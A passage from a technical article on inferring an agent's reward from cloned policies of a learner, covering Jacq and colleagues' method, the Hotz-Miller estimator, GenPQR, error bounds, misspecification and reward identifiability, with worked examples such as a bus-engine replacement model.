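To get the targets $\bar r_k$, the observer first clones the policy from each batch. A second set of networks then learns the KL divergences, which Jacq and colleagues found less noisy than calculating the whole target from the clones. (Their published formula for the target leaves out the logarithm of the probability, presumably by mistake.)

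On larger problems, minimising this loss from a random start gave rewards that did not generalise to new states. Jacq and colleagues therefore start from the log-probabilities of a policy cloned from the last batch. If the learner had finished learning, its last two policies would be identical, the KL term would be zero, and those log-probabilities would be a correct shaped reward.

In the robot experiments, they used 3,000 training steps for this starting point and 1,000 for reconciling the pairs. They report no results for the starting point alone, so it's unclear how much the earlier clones contributed.

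### How well it worked

The gridworld in these experiments has a goal in the bottom-right corner and a smaller attraction in the bottom-left. In the test with exact policies, a single soft improvement raised the learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72. The learner was still poor at the task, but an agent trained on the reward inferred from its policies before and after the improvement scored 5.68, the highest possible. All scores include the entropy bonus.

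The observer then had to clone the policies of four kinds of learner, with 1,000 state-action pairs from each policy:

| Learner | Learner's best score | New agent's score | Policies observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.18 | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 10 |

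Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer equals or outperforms the learner whatever algorithm the learner uses. This somewhat overstates the result for Q-learning, where the observer's average was lower than the learner's, although the ranges overlap. The observer had more data in this case than in any other. More data can't correct the underlying problem, which is that a Q-learner updates its estimates one action at a time, so its successive policies are not soft improvements of each other.

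The result for random improvements is less impressive than it looks. Jacq and colleagues generated this learner's policies by mixing a uniform policy with the optimal one in changing proportions, so its behaviour indicated the optimal policy from the start, unlike a real learner's.

According to Theorem 2, the observer's wrong temperature, 0.7 instead of 0.3, only multiplies the reward by 2.3. The mistake would cancel out if the new agent also trained with a temperature of 0.7.

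Jacq and colleagues also tested the algorithm on four simulated robots that learned by proximal policy optimization. They scaled the scores so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. The new agents scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.53 on Ant, a four-legged walker, and 1.40 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Two standard IRL methods had scored between 0.80 and 1.15 in other papers, but they imitated near-optimal experts, which left little room for improvement. The learners in this test had stopped early, and each new agent started from a clone of the learner's last behaviour and trained for another 30 updates. The scores show that training on the inferred reward improved performance on the true reward. Jacq and colleagues did not give the learner the same extra training, so the scores don't show that the inferred reward was as good as the true one.

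On Hopper, the new agent scored −0.99. It started from a clone of the learner's last observed policy but ended up about as far below the first observed policy as the last was above it. Jacq and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

### Several learners at once

*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the method to agents that learn in the same environment and try to infer each other's rewards. Each agent makes soft improvements as though the others' policies were fixed. Since the others are changing too, an update may make an agent worse off, but Theorem 2 still applies because it depends only on how the agent updates its policy.

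They tested this with two agents on a three-by-three grid. Each agent's reward depended on its distance from the goal and from the other agent. The average correlation between inferred and true rewards was between 0.44 and 0.54, which they call high. Correlating the rewards inferred in one version of the task with the true rewards of another still gave 0.32 to 0.40, so much of the agreement comes from features that the two tasks share. However, correlation is a harsh measure here, because even a perfectly inferred reward can differ from the true one by a shaping term.

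Caliskan and colleagues also give the observer a way to check an inferred reward without knowing the true one. The observer predicts the learner's next policy from the inferred reward, then compares the prediction with what the learner does. If the predicted and actual log-probabilities differ by less than $\delta$ for every action in every state, the inferred reward is within $\tau\delta(1+\gamma)$ of a shaped version of the true reward. With $\tau = 0.3$, $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is less than 0.06.

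### Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator

If an agent has settled on a softmax policy, the difference between two actions' log-probabilities, multiplied by $\tau$, is the difference between their long-run values. Economists used this idea well before it appeared in IRL. They estimate people's preferences from records of repeated decisions, such as when to take a job or have a child. The usual method was to guess the preferences, work out the best plan by reasoning backwards from the last period, compare it with the data, and repeat with another guess.

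Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to avoid solving the planning problem for every guess at the reward. In their model, people's choices look random only because each option has a payoff, called a shock, that the person choosing can see but the economist can't. They prove that if the distribution of the shocks is known, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between the options' long-run values. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the probabilities are a softmax of those values, so the mathematics is the same as for an agent with an entropy bonus.

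The economist first estimates how often people choose each option in each situation and what happens next. Tabulating the choice frequencies is behaviour cloning. The economist can then calculate long-run values under any candidate preferences by adding up future payoffs, weighted by the estimated probabilities of later choices.

The calculation has to include the shocks, because people tend to choose an option when its shock is favourable. With Gumbel shocks and a temperature of 1, an option chosen with probability $p$ has an average shock of $0.577 - \ln p$ when it is chosen. This is 0.68 for an option chosen 90 per cent of the time and 2.88 for one chosen 10 per cent of the time. The economist then picks the preferences whose predicted choices best match the data.

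Hotz and Miller applied the method to married couples in the 1975 National Fertility Survey, who chose between no contraception, a temporary method and sterilisation. Sterilisation made the calculation easier because it is irreversible and leaves no later choices. Some family histories were rare or missing from the data, so Hotz and Miller pooled couples with similar histories, much as a neural network generalises to squares the agent seldom entered.

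They also used couples of different ages to represent the stages of a single couple's life. This works only if people in the same situation make each choice with the same probability, whenever the economist observes them. A learner violates this assumption because its choices in a given state change with experience.

### From two probabilities to a reward

A standard example in this literature is Harold Zurcher, a bus maintenance superintendent whose decisions John Rust modelled in 1987. Each month, he either keeps a bus's engine or replaces it. Suppose his clone keeps a new engine with probability 0.9 and a worn one with probability 0.4. An engine he keeps will be worn next month, and a replacement will count as new. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1.

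For a worn engine, $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$, so keeping it is worth 0.41 less than replacing it in the long run. Part of this difference comes from next month, when the bus will have a worn engine instead of a new one. To separate out the immediate reward, the observer has to know how much a new engine is worth.

The clone's action probabilities can't determine this without a further assumption, called a normalisation. *Hotz-Miller approach*, a set of lecture notes from Caltech, sets the reward of one action to zero in every state. Here that action can be replacing the engine, which is reasonable if a replacement costs the same whatever the state of the old engine. Replacing also leads to a new engine from either state, so its long-run value $Q$ is the same in both.

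Under a softmax, $\ln \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the overall value of the state. The two probabilities of replacement, 0.1 and 0.6, therefore give

$$V(\text{new}) - V(\text{worn}) = \ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$$

Keeping a worn engine instead of replacing it loses $0.9 \times 1.79 = 1.61$ from next month onwards but is only 0.41 worse overall, so its immediate reward must be about 1.2 higher. For a new engine, the same calculation gives about 3.8, so a worn engine costs 2.6 more per month to run.

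These figures depend heavily on the observer's assumptions, and the clone fits the alternatives below equally well. If the observer thought Zurcher cared only about the current month, they would conclude that keeping a worn engine was immediately 0.41 worse, instead of 1.2 better. If they assumed that keeping an engine earned the same reward whether it was new or worn, they would conclude that keeping it was 1.1 worse.

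### Classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), by van der Laan and colleagues, turns this calculation into a general method called GenPQR. The observer chooses a reference policy $\mu$ and a function $g$, and assumes that the average reward under $\mu$ in each state is $g(s)$. In the bus example, $\mu$ always replaces the engine and $g$ is zero. The observer could instead set the average reward over all actions to zero, or estimate $g$ from other data.

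The classification step is behaviour cloning, which gives the log-probabilities $\ln \hat\pi(a|s)$. The observer then treats them as a reward and calculates the long-run value of each action for an agent that follows $\mu$:

$$Q(s,a) = \ln \hat\pi(a|s) - g(s) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\sum_{a'} \mu(a'|s') \, Q(s',a')\right]$$

The inferred reward measures how much better each action is than the reference policy's average:

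$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_b \mu(b|s) \, Q(s,b) + g(s)$$

The observer uses the regressions to find $Q$. The observer starts with $Q = 0$, calculates the right-hand side of the first equation for every recorded step, and fits a model that predicts these values from the state and action. The model becomes the new $Q$, and the observer repeats the process.

With a discount factor of 0.9, up to 43 per cent of the initial error in $Q$ can remain after eight rounds. But errors that are the same for every action in a state cancel out in the reward. In the bus example, two rounds give the exact reward, even though $Q$ is still far from its final values.

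Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the typical error in the reward is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C_\mu C}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{d_Q}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{\frac{d_\pi}{n}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded steps, and $d_Q$ and $d_\pi$ measure the complexity of the models for $Q$ and the clone. The term $\varepsilon$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data because the model for $Q$ isn't flexible enough. $C$ measures how well the record covers the states that $\mu$ would visit, and $p$ is the smallest probability of any action, so rare actions weaken the guarantee.

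$C_\mu$ is the largest ratio between an action's probability under $\mu$ and under the agent's policy. In the bus example it is 10, because Zurcher replaces a new engine only 10 per cent of the time. An observer who can choose the reference action should therefore pick one that the agent takes often.

The main simulation had five actions and 1,000 trajectories of ten steps each:

| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation with true reward |
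|---|---|---|
| GenPQR with behaviour cloning | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR with a policy from adversarial IRL | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| Log-probabilities alone | 3.40 | 0.37 |

Ordinary behaviour cloning worked better than adversarial IRL, which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish it from the agent. The regression model also made a large difference. With decision trees instead of neural networks, GenPQR's error rose to 1.07 for both kinds of clone.

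DeepPQR, an earlier method, estimates long-run values only from the steps where the agent took the reference action. With 40 possible actions there were few such steps, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The simulated agent followed a softmax policy, and the observer knew its temperature, its discount factor and an action with zero reward. The tests don't show how well GenPQR performs when these assumptions fail.

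### When the clone is enough

Log-probabilities did badly in that table, but they are as good as the true reward for comparing policies' values if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under both. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's value from a given starting state, so it cancels out of the difference.

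Suppose a bus's worn engine is either kept every month or replaced every month. Under the inferred reward, always keeping it earns 1.207 a month, or 12.07 in total after discounting, and always replacing it earns 0. With the log-probabilities as the reward, the totals are −9.16 for keeping and −21.23 for replacing, which also differ by 12.07. An observer could therefore, without choosing a normalisation, rank maintenance plans that Zurcher never tried.

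This no longer works when the dynamics change. If the supplier began delivering worn engines, replacing an engine would achieve nothing. The inferred reward is correctly higher for keeping the old engine, by 1.2. The log-probability is still higher for replacing it, by 0.41, because it includes the later benefit that a replacement used to bring. To predict how the agent would respond to new circumstances, the observer needs the actual reward and therefore the right normalisation.

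### What each approach assumes about the agent

| | Parameter changes | Two successive clones | One clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent behaves | Follows the policy gradient | Makes soft policy improvements | Has settled on a softmax policy |
| What the clones must get right | Weights | Probabilities | Probabilities |
| What the observer must know | Update rule and type of network | Discount factor | Discount factor and normalisation |
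| What sets the scale | Learning rate | Temperature | Temperature |

The softmax assumption is strong because a policy-gradient learner's action probabilities depend on how long it has trained as well as on the reward. Without an entropy bonus, the learner puts more and more probability on its best move as it trains. If it has two moves and the probability of the better one rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the log-odds double from 4.6 to 9.2. An observer who applies the softmax formula would conclude that the gap in value had doubled, even though the reward hadn't changed.

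Using two successive clones doesn't solve this problem if the learner changes slowly. A soft improvement switches completely to a new softmax, but an agent that takes small gradient steps barely changes between bundles. If the probabilities in a square move from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.602, 0.299 and 0.099, the KL divergence is about 0.00001, and Theorem 2 gives nearly the same answer as treating the learner as an expert. This may be why Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the policy-gradient learner in the tests by Ramponi and colleagues.

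A single clone of a learner can be enough if the learner's mistakes eventually stop mattering. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for their softmax learner, an observer who applies the softmax formula to the action frequencies so far will approach the true values, provided the observer knows the temperature and the sum of the values in each state. For example, if the learner moved right a third of the time on its first 100 visits to a square and 60 per cent of the time on the next 900, the overall frequency is already 57 per cent. But the observer has to wait for the later visits, so the method is little help to someone who needs the reward while the agent is still a beginner.

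An observer who doesn't know how the agent learns could adapt Caliskan and colleagues' check. The observer would infer one reward from the early clones under the policy-gradient model and another under the soft-improvement model, use each reward to predict the later clones, and keep the model that predicts them better.

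## How errors in the clones become errors in the reward

A clone can predict nearly all of an agent's moves and still lead the observer to the wrong reward, because calculating a reward from clones magnifies small errors. Methods based on parameter changes subtract one clone's parameters from the next's, which cancels most of what the clones have in common but keeps the noise in both. Methods based on action probabilities take logarithms, which turn a tiny error in a small probability into a large error in value.

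### Subtracting two noisy clones

Consider an invented agent with two actions, A and B. The observer trains two successive clones on 100 actions each. The agent chose A 60 times in the first batch and 66 times in the second. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of choosing A, the clones' parameters are $\ln(60/40) = 0.405$ and $\ln(66/34) = 0.663$, so the agent seems to have moved 0.26 towards A. The standard error of this change is

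$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{66} + \frac{1}{34}} = 0.29$$

which is larger than the change itself. Even if the agent's log-odds really rose by 0.26, about one pair of batches in five would show a fall, and the observer would conclude that the agent was learning to prefer B. Yet both clones are decent imitations, with probabilities that are typically within 0.05 of the truth.

The observer would need about 3,200 actions per clone to reduce the standard error to a fifth of the change. If the agent had chosen A 63 times in the second batch instead of 66, the change would be half as large and the observer would need about 13,200 actions per clone. As with the gridworld bundles, the difference between policies is harder to measure when they are more similar.

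It helps to compare clones that are further apart. If the log-odds rise by 0.26 five times in a row, the first and last clones differ by 1.29, with a standard error of only 0.34. LOGEL's least-squares formula partly does this. An error in a clone from the middle of the series makes one difference too large and the next too small. If the gradient matrix and the step size stay the same, these errors cancel and only the first and last clones affect the answer. In practice the gradient changes as the agent learns, so the errors don't cancel completely.

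### Taking the logarithm of a rare action

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a clone's probability for some action is too low by 0.005. If the true probability is 0.5, the clone's log-probability is too low by 0.01. If the true probability is 0.01, the clone's probability is half as large, and its log-probability is too low by 0.69. (If the probability were too high by 0.005 instead, the log-probability would be too high by 0.41.) With a temperature of 1, these are also the errors in the action's estimated value.

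The total variation distance is 0.005 in both cases, so a cloning guarantee stated in that distance is the same for both. Unlike squared error, maximum likelihood penalises the error in the rare action more heavily, but it can't make up for missing data. An action with probability 0.01 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 choices. The observer needs about 9,900 choices to estimate its log-probability with a standard error of 0.1, compared with 100 choices for an action with probability 0.5.

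A clone's errors in one state also affect the inferred rewards in others. In the bus example, the inferred reward for keeping a worn engine depends on how often Zurcher replaces a new one. Suppose he replaces new engines 1 per cent of the time, but the clone does so only 0.5 per cent of the time. The inferred reward for keeping a worn engine is then 0.62 too high, even if the clone imitates his decisions about worn engines perfectly. The inferred reward for keeping a new engine is 1.32 too high, because the error enters that calculation twice.

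GenPQR's error bound relies on a more general theorem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, which multiplies the clone's typical error in log-probability by a factor that grows with the discount factor. Even if the record covers the relevant states and actions ideally, this factor is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the bus example, because it requires the reference policy to reach every state that follows a recorded action, and a policy of always replacing the engine never leads to a worn engine.

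A simple precaution is to set a minimum for the clone's probabilities, which keeps the logarithms from becoming extreme. But this makes actions with probabilities below the minimum seem better than they are. With a minimum of 0.01, an action that the agent takes once in a thousand choices would seem 2.3 points better.

### The bound for LOGEL

Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound on LOGEL's error that includes the cloning step. They assume that the agent's action is a number drawn from a normal distribution, whose mean is a weighted sum of features of the state. Maximum-likelihood cloning is then ordinary linear regression. For a single learning step, with high probability,

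$$\lVert \hat\omega - \omega \rVert \le O\left(\frac{M + M_S^2 M_R}{\sigma_{\min}(\nabla\psi)} \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n\eta}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of trajectories, and $M$, $M_S$ and $M_R$ are upper bounds on the gradient matrix, the state features and the reward features. If the recorded states barely differ in some respect, $\eta$ is small and the regression is unreliable. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data.

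The clones' errors enter the proof in two places. The observed parameter change is the difference between two clones, so in the worst case their errors add up. The observer also uses a clone's score function to estimate the gradient matrix, so an error in that clone distorts both the predicted parameter change and the observed one.

The term $\sigma_{\min}(\nabla\psi)$ measures how strongly the policy gradient responds to the combination of rewards that affects it least. In the earlier example with a blue and an orange area, it is 0.29. If the observer measures the first parameter's change as 0.32 instead of 0.29, the inferred rewards are 7.7 and −3.2 instead of 7 and −3. If the second parameter affected the two areas in almost the same proportion as the first, raising their expected counts by 0.4 and 0.18 instead of 0.1 and 0.4, $\sigma_{\min}$ would fall to 0.014, and the same 0.03 error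 would give rewards of 12.4 and −15.

The bound is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, one of the lemmas behind it contains a factor of $T/(1-\gamma)$, which the final statement absorbs into the $O$ notation. This factor is 15,000 in the 2024 gridworld, which has 15 steps and a discount factor of 0.999. Second, Ramponi and colleagues set the learning rate to 1 and say this loses no generality. But a learner with a rate of 0.01 changes its parameters a hundredth as much, while the clones are as noisy as before, so errors in the estimated parameter change affect the inferred reward 100 times as much.

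### Agents that never make mistakes

If an agent always picks an optimal action, its exact action probabilities show only how it chooses between equally good actions, so the observer needs to know only which actions it is willing to take. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) states an error bound for this case, extending a single-agent result by Metelli and colleagues (2021) to several agents.

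A reward is feasible for a policy if the policy is optimal under it. For every reward $r$ that is feasible for the agent, there is a reward $\hat r$ that is feasible for the clone and satisfies

$$|r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)| \le \zeta \, m(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} |V(s')| \, e(s')$$

Here $m(s,a)$ is 1 if the clone sometimes takes action $a$ in state $s$ but the agent never does, and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\zeta$ is how much worse the action is than the best one. In the second term, $e(s')$ is the error in the observer's estimate of how likely the action is to lead to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the value of that state.

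If the agent chooses right and down equally often because they are equally good, a clone that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has no first-term error. A clone that also moves left with probability 0.001 incurs the full penalty $\zeta$, because under the optimality assumption even one move left implies that left is as good as the other two moves. Networks with a softmax output give every action some probability, so the observer has to treat very small probabilities as zero. A table of observed frequencies avoids the problem in visited states, but the problem returns in unvisited states if the observer fills their empty rows with one third for each move.

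The bound covers only one direction, however. If the clone omits an action that the agent takes, the bound doesn't increase, because some reward close to the true one remains feasible. But rewards that heavily penalise the missing action are then feasible too.

Tian and colleagues use symmetry to reduce the error. If robots should behave the same way after a rotation or reflection of their surroundings, the observer can add rotated and reflected copies of each demonstration to the data. They prove that adding these copies never increases the worst-case bound. However, the policy itself has to be symmetric, and it will not be if the learner has explored only one side of its environment.

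### Rewards that behaviour barely reveals

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents that follow a softmax policy and whose reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. If the environment is deterministic and the assumptions hold, then for large enough $n$ the error in the inferred weights $\hat\omega$ satisfies

$$(\hat\omega - \omega)^\top H (\hat\omega - \omega) \lesssim \frac{\tau d \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

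where $n$ is the number of trajectories and $\tau$ is the temperature. This is a fast rate, because many earlier guarantees in IRL shrink only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor.

The matrix $H$ determines how much weight the bound gives to each error in the reward. In a deterministic environment, $H$ is the covariance of the feature totals across the agent's trajectories, divided by the temperature. A feature that hardly varies between trajectories gets almost no weight, so the estimate of its reward can be far off without violating the bound.

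Suppose a driver cares about delays and crashes. Delay has a variance of 1 across trips, and one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash. If $\tau$ is 1 and the two features are uncorrelated, 1,000 trips give a typical error of about 0.03 in the weight on delay and 3.2 in the weight on crashes. The error in the crash weight is 100 times as large, but both errors change the predicted trips by the same small amount. The more a driver wants to avoid crashes, the less we can learn from their trips about how strong that preference is. This is one reason to observe drivers who are still learning, since they still have accidents.

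Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the weighted error and the KL divergence between the true and predicted trajectories are the same up to a constant factor. A close match in behaviour therefore guarantees an accurate reward only in this weighted sense.

They also compare cloning with methods that allow only policies that are softmax-optimal for some candidate reward. In a grid with five coloured areas, such a method estimates five weights, however many squares there are, while an ordinary clone may need separate probabilities for every square. The restricted method is better when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated, as long as one of the candidate rewards explains the behaviour. If none does, more data will lead the observer to the best-fitting wrong reward. The analysis also assumes that all the trajectories come from one policy, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent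 that is still learning.

### A wrong model of the agent

Observers also make errors when they assume the wrong relationship between reward and behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong the inferred reward can be. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders.

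The result covers any model in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy, including the softmax model. For any margin of error in the policy, however small, there are two rewards with nearly opposite rankings whose policies differ by less than that margin. A clone trained on samples always has some error, so its accuracy alone can't guarantee that the inferred reward is even roughly right.

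Suppose two options are worth 5.001 and 5 to an agent. With a temperature of 1, the agent picks the better one 50.025 per cent of the time. If the values were swapped, it would pick the same option 49.975 per cent of the time. An observer would need about 16 million choices to be reasonably sure which case was true. Ignoring rewards close to zero doesn't solve the problem, because adding a large constant to every reward can make them all large without changing the agent's preferences.

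Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is a worst-case result, which one bad pair of rewards is enough to prove. Their distance also rescales rewards, so a difference of 0.001 counts like a strong preference, even though an observer who gets that choice wrong loses very little. The result is more worrying for clones of beginners, whose behaviour can be close to random even when their choices matter a lot.

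Skalse and Abate find the same fragility when the observer has the wrong discount factor. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a halfway point first. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99, but the agent's is 0.98. Adding 990 points to the first leg of the longer route and subtracting 1,000 from the second leaves the observer's prediction unchanged, because $990 - 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 0$. For the agent, the change makes the longer route worth 10 points more. The observer therefore can't distinguish two rewards that may lead the agent to take different routes.

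Such examples depend on very large rewards that almost cancel out, and a normalisation can exclude them. In the bus example, where replacing an engine always has a reward of zero, raising the assumed discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the inferred reward for keeping a worn engine only from 1.21 to 1.30.

A wrong model of the environment can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to move right has an equal chance of going right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 point for each outcome. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so the agent's behaviour on the slippery grid doesn't reveal which one it has. On a grid where moves always succeed, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

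More data don't fix these problems. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier paper, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), covers experts who are not quite optimal. If each expert's return can differ from an optimal agent's by up to $\varepsilon$ under any candidate reward, the guarantee for $K$ experts weakens by $2K\varepsilon$, however many trajectories the observer collects. For one expert with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it weakens by 1, and a beginner's $\varepsilon$ would usually be much larger.

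### Unvisited states and compounding errors

A clone's predictions for unvisited states can also create false rewards. In Jacq and colleagues' method, the inferred reward for a move includes the KL divergence between the old and new clones in the next state. Suppose the agent stops entering a square where it used to move right, down and left with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the new clone reverts to a probability of one third for each move, the divergence is 0.20. With a temperature of 1, the observer would add about that much to the reward for entering a square that the agent has learned to avoid.

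Errors can build up further when the observer runs the clone. Suppose the clone has a 1% chance of making a wrong move at each step, and a wrong move takes it somewhere unfamiliar, from which it never recovers. It then spends an average of 1.1 steps off course in a run of 15 steps, and 73 in a run of 150. The average grows much faster than the length of the run because every step after a mistake is also off course.

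*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists compounding errors among the main difficulties of learning from a fixed record, along with the lack of data on behaviour the agent never showed. Letting the imitator act in the environment reduces the problem, because the imitator can then learn what happens after its own mistakes.

LOGEL avoids this kind of compounding because it doesn't have to run the clone. It evaluates the score function in states that the agent actually visited. Errors do compound when an observer simulates the clone to estimate how often the agent meets each feature. They also compound when an observer starts a new agent from the clone, as Jacq and colleagues did with their robots, although further training can correct some of the mistakes.

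The error can grow again when the observer uses the inferred reward in a new environment. Observers usually estimate the reward first, then treat it as correct while training a new agent. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that errors from the first step then carry over in direct proportion to their size. They instead solve the equations for both environments together, so the new environment's equations influence the solution of the original's. To a first approximation, errors in solving the original environment's equations then have no effect on the new agent's values. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator supported the theory.

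This advantage depends on the recorded data covering the states that matter in the new environment, and sampling errors remain in the estimates of how the two environments behave. Hao and colleagues also treat the original agent's policy as known in their main analysis and leave cloned policies to an extension, so their main result doesn't remove errors in the clone itself.

### Clones that follow the wrong cue

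A clone can predict actions well by relying on cues that don't cause them. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this causal confusion in 2019 and gave the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone trained on video that includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when someone steps into the road.

Suppose the driver brakes for 20 video frames at a time and the brake light comes on after the first. A clone that uses only the light correctly predicts braking in 19 of the 20 frames but misses the first, in which the driver decided to brake. Testing the clone on new recordings won't expose the mistake, because the light follows the brakes there too. An observer who infers a reward from this clone could conclude that the driver likes to brake when the light is on and doesn't care about pedestrians.

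An agent's previous action can be misleading in the same way. An agent walking right usually keeps walking right, so a clone that sees the last move can predict the next one well by repeating it. The observer could leave such inputs out, but some agents do use their past actions to decide what to do next.

If an observer can query the agent's checkpoints, a better test is to change one part of the state, such as the dashboard light, and see whether the agent and the clone both react. An observer with only a record of the agent's behaviour can train another clone without the suspicious input and compare the rewards inferred from the two clones. If the rewards differ, the choice of input matters, but the comparison alone doesn't show which clone is right.

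This problem doesn't arise in the gridworld because the state is just the agent's square. It is more likely with camera images, long histories or other inputs that contain many clues about the same action.

### Training clones from different seeds

A common way to check a clone is to train it several times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. The observer then infers a reward from each series of clones and looks at how much the rewards vary. Comparing the weights directly would be misleading, because networks with different weights can have the same policy.

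Disagreement among the clones or their estimated rewards shows where the result depends on arbitrary details of training. If five clones agree about the centre square but give very different action probabilities in the bottom-left corner, the data probably contain little information about that corner. If the clones' action probabilities are similar but their estimated rewards vary widely, this suggests that the reward calculation is magnifying small errors, for example in the probabilities of rare actions.

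Agreement between seeds is much weaker evidence. In the example with 60 and 66 choices of A, every well-trained clone would reproduce the same frequencies, so different seeds would give almost the same change of 0.26. The standard error would still be 0.29, because all the clones learned from the same 200 actions. To measure this sampling error, the observer can use the bootstrap, which means drawing whole trajectories at random from each bundle, with replacement, and training new clones on each sample. The bootstrap can't supply behaviour that is missing from the record, such as what the agent does in a square that no recorded trajectory enters.

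Clones can also agree in unvisited states because they started with similar predictions. Networks with small initial weights often give every action nearly equal probability at first. If training barely changes those probabilities in an unvisited state, the clones from all the seeds will predict that the agent moves nearly at random there.

The clones share any bias in the method, as the ten reward networks in the 2024 gridworld experiment did. If an entropy term keeps a decisive agent's preferred action at 84 per cent, it does so for every seed. Mixing old and new policies in a bundle, relying on a dashboard light or assuming the wrong discount factor also affects every clone. Suppose the inferred rewards vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1 but share a bias of 0.3. With ten seeds, the 95 per cent interval for the average is roughly ±0.07, but its centre is probably about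 0.3 too high or too low.

To look for shared bias, the observer has to change the assumptions as well as the seed, for example by varying the bundle size, the network, the inputs, the entropy term or the model of how the agent learns. Sivakumar and colleagues did some of this when they tested mismatched networks, and they found differences that repeated runs with one network would have missed.

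## What perfect clones would still leave undetermined

Even if every clone were exact, more than one reward would fit the agent's behaviour. The range of rewards that fit depends on where the observer watched the agent and how the agent learns.

### Two rewards for one superintendent

Reward shaping, which adds $f(s) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s')]$ to the reward for any function $f$ of the state, leaves a softmax agent's action probabilities unchanged.

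The first reward below is the one inferred earlier for Harold Zurcher, the bus superintendent, using a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The second adds shaping to the first, with $f = -10$ for a new engine and $f = 0$ for a worn one.

| | First reward | Second reward | Probability under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 3.8 | −6.2 | 0.9 |
| Replace a new engine | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |
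| Keep a worn engine | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Replace a worn engine | 0 | 9 | 0.6 |

The second reward describes a man who loves replacing worn engines and hates running new ones. The 9 points he gets for a replacement exactly offset the later penalty for running the new engine, so he behaves just like a man who finds worn engines expensive to run.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in this case. If the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature $\tau$, the rewards that fit a softmax policy are exactly

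$$r(s,a) = \tau \ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

with one reward for each function $v$, which is the agent's value function under that reward. In the 49-square gridworld, a reward for each square and move consists of 147 numbers. An exact clone supplies 98 independent ones, since the three probabilities in a square must add up to 1, and 49 remain free.

The two rewards lead to different behaviour if the supplier starts delivering worn engines. Zurcher would keep a worn engine 77 per cent of the time under the first reward, but replace it more than 99.9 per cent of the time under the second.

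This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 result that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever the dynamics. Their shaping term depends on the state the agent reaches, so it would adjust when the supplier changed. But an inferred reward with one number per state and action has the old dynamics built into it.

### The same agent under other conditions

A policy reflects both immediate rewards and the value of what comes later. Observing agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors or dynamics can separate the two.

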